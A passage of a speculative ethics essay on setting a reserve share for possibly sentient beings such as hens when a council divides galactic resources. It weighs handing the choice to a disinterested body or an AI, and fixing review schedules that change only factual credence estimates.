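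### Giving the choice to somebody else

A body whose members keep nothing from the division would have no financial reason to favour a small share. The council could pay the members a fixed amount, and choose them by lot so that it can't pack the body with sympathisers. People from other countries might be suitable members for a dispute over one country's farmland, but in a division of the galaxies every human candidate belongs to a group that might get less.

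A fixed salary would not remove loyalty to one's own species or the temptation to look for a result that everybody in the room can accept. According to *Moral Disagreement and Artificial Intelligence*, solutions that aim at mutual acceptance are the most popular among people who work on AI ethics. They suit disputes in which everyone affected can accept or refuse. Hens can do neither, so a body that looked for the most acceptable share would mostly find out what the bargaining parties were prepared to give. It would need instructions to look for the right share, or the best-supported one, even if nobody liked it.

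An AI could do the job only if somebody first decided how it should weigh moral disagreements, so its designers would face the same problem. A disinterested body also has little power, because the bargaining parties appoint it and hold the resources. They can ignore a figure they dislike unless they hand over the reserve, or at least control of it, before the body reports.

### Reviews on a fixed date

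Scheduled reviews suit uncertain answers much better than arbitrary ones. A review can take account of new evidence about sentience, but there will be no new evidence about the right level of risk aversion. Reopening that question every ten years would only give each side another chance to win.

A council could therefore fix the constants permanently and let the reviews change only the factual estimates. Suppose it chooses the veil at γ = 1 and admits the other beings according to its credence that they have experiences. At 20% credence, the share is 17 units. It would rise to 29 if the next review raised the credence to 40%, or fall to 9 if the review lowered it to 10%. Members could still pressure whoever estimated the credence, but they would have to argue publicly about hens with people who study them.

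Reviews without such limits would make more likely the gradual cuts that a round number helps to resist. If each review cut the share by a twentieth of its current size, a reserve of 20 units would fall to about 12 after ten reviews. The council could require stronger evidence or a larger majority for a cut than for an increase, but that would add another precautionary margin, and the council would have to justify its size too.

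A review is also of little use once all the resources have been released. Releasing them in stages, an idea from the supplement to *AI 2040*, would at least leave some for future reviewers to divide.
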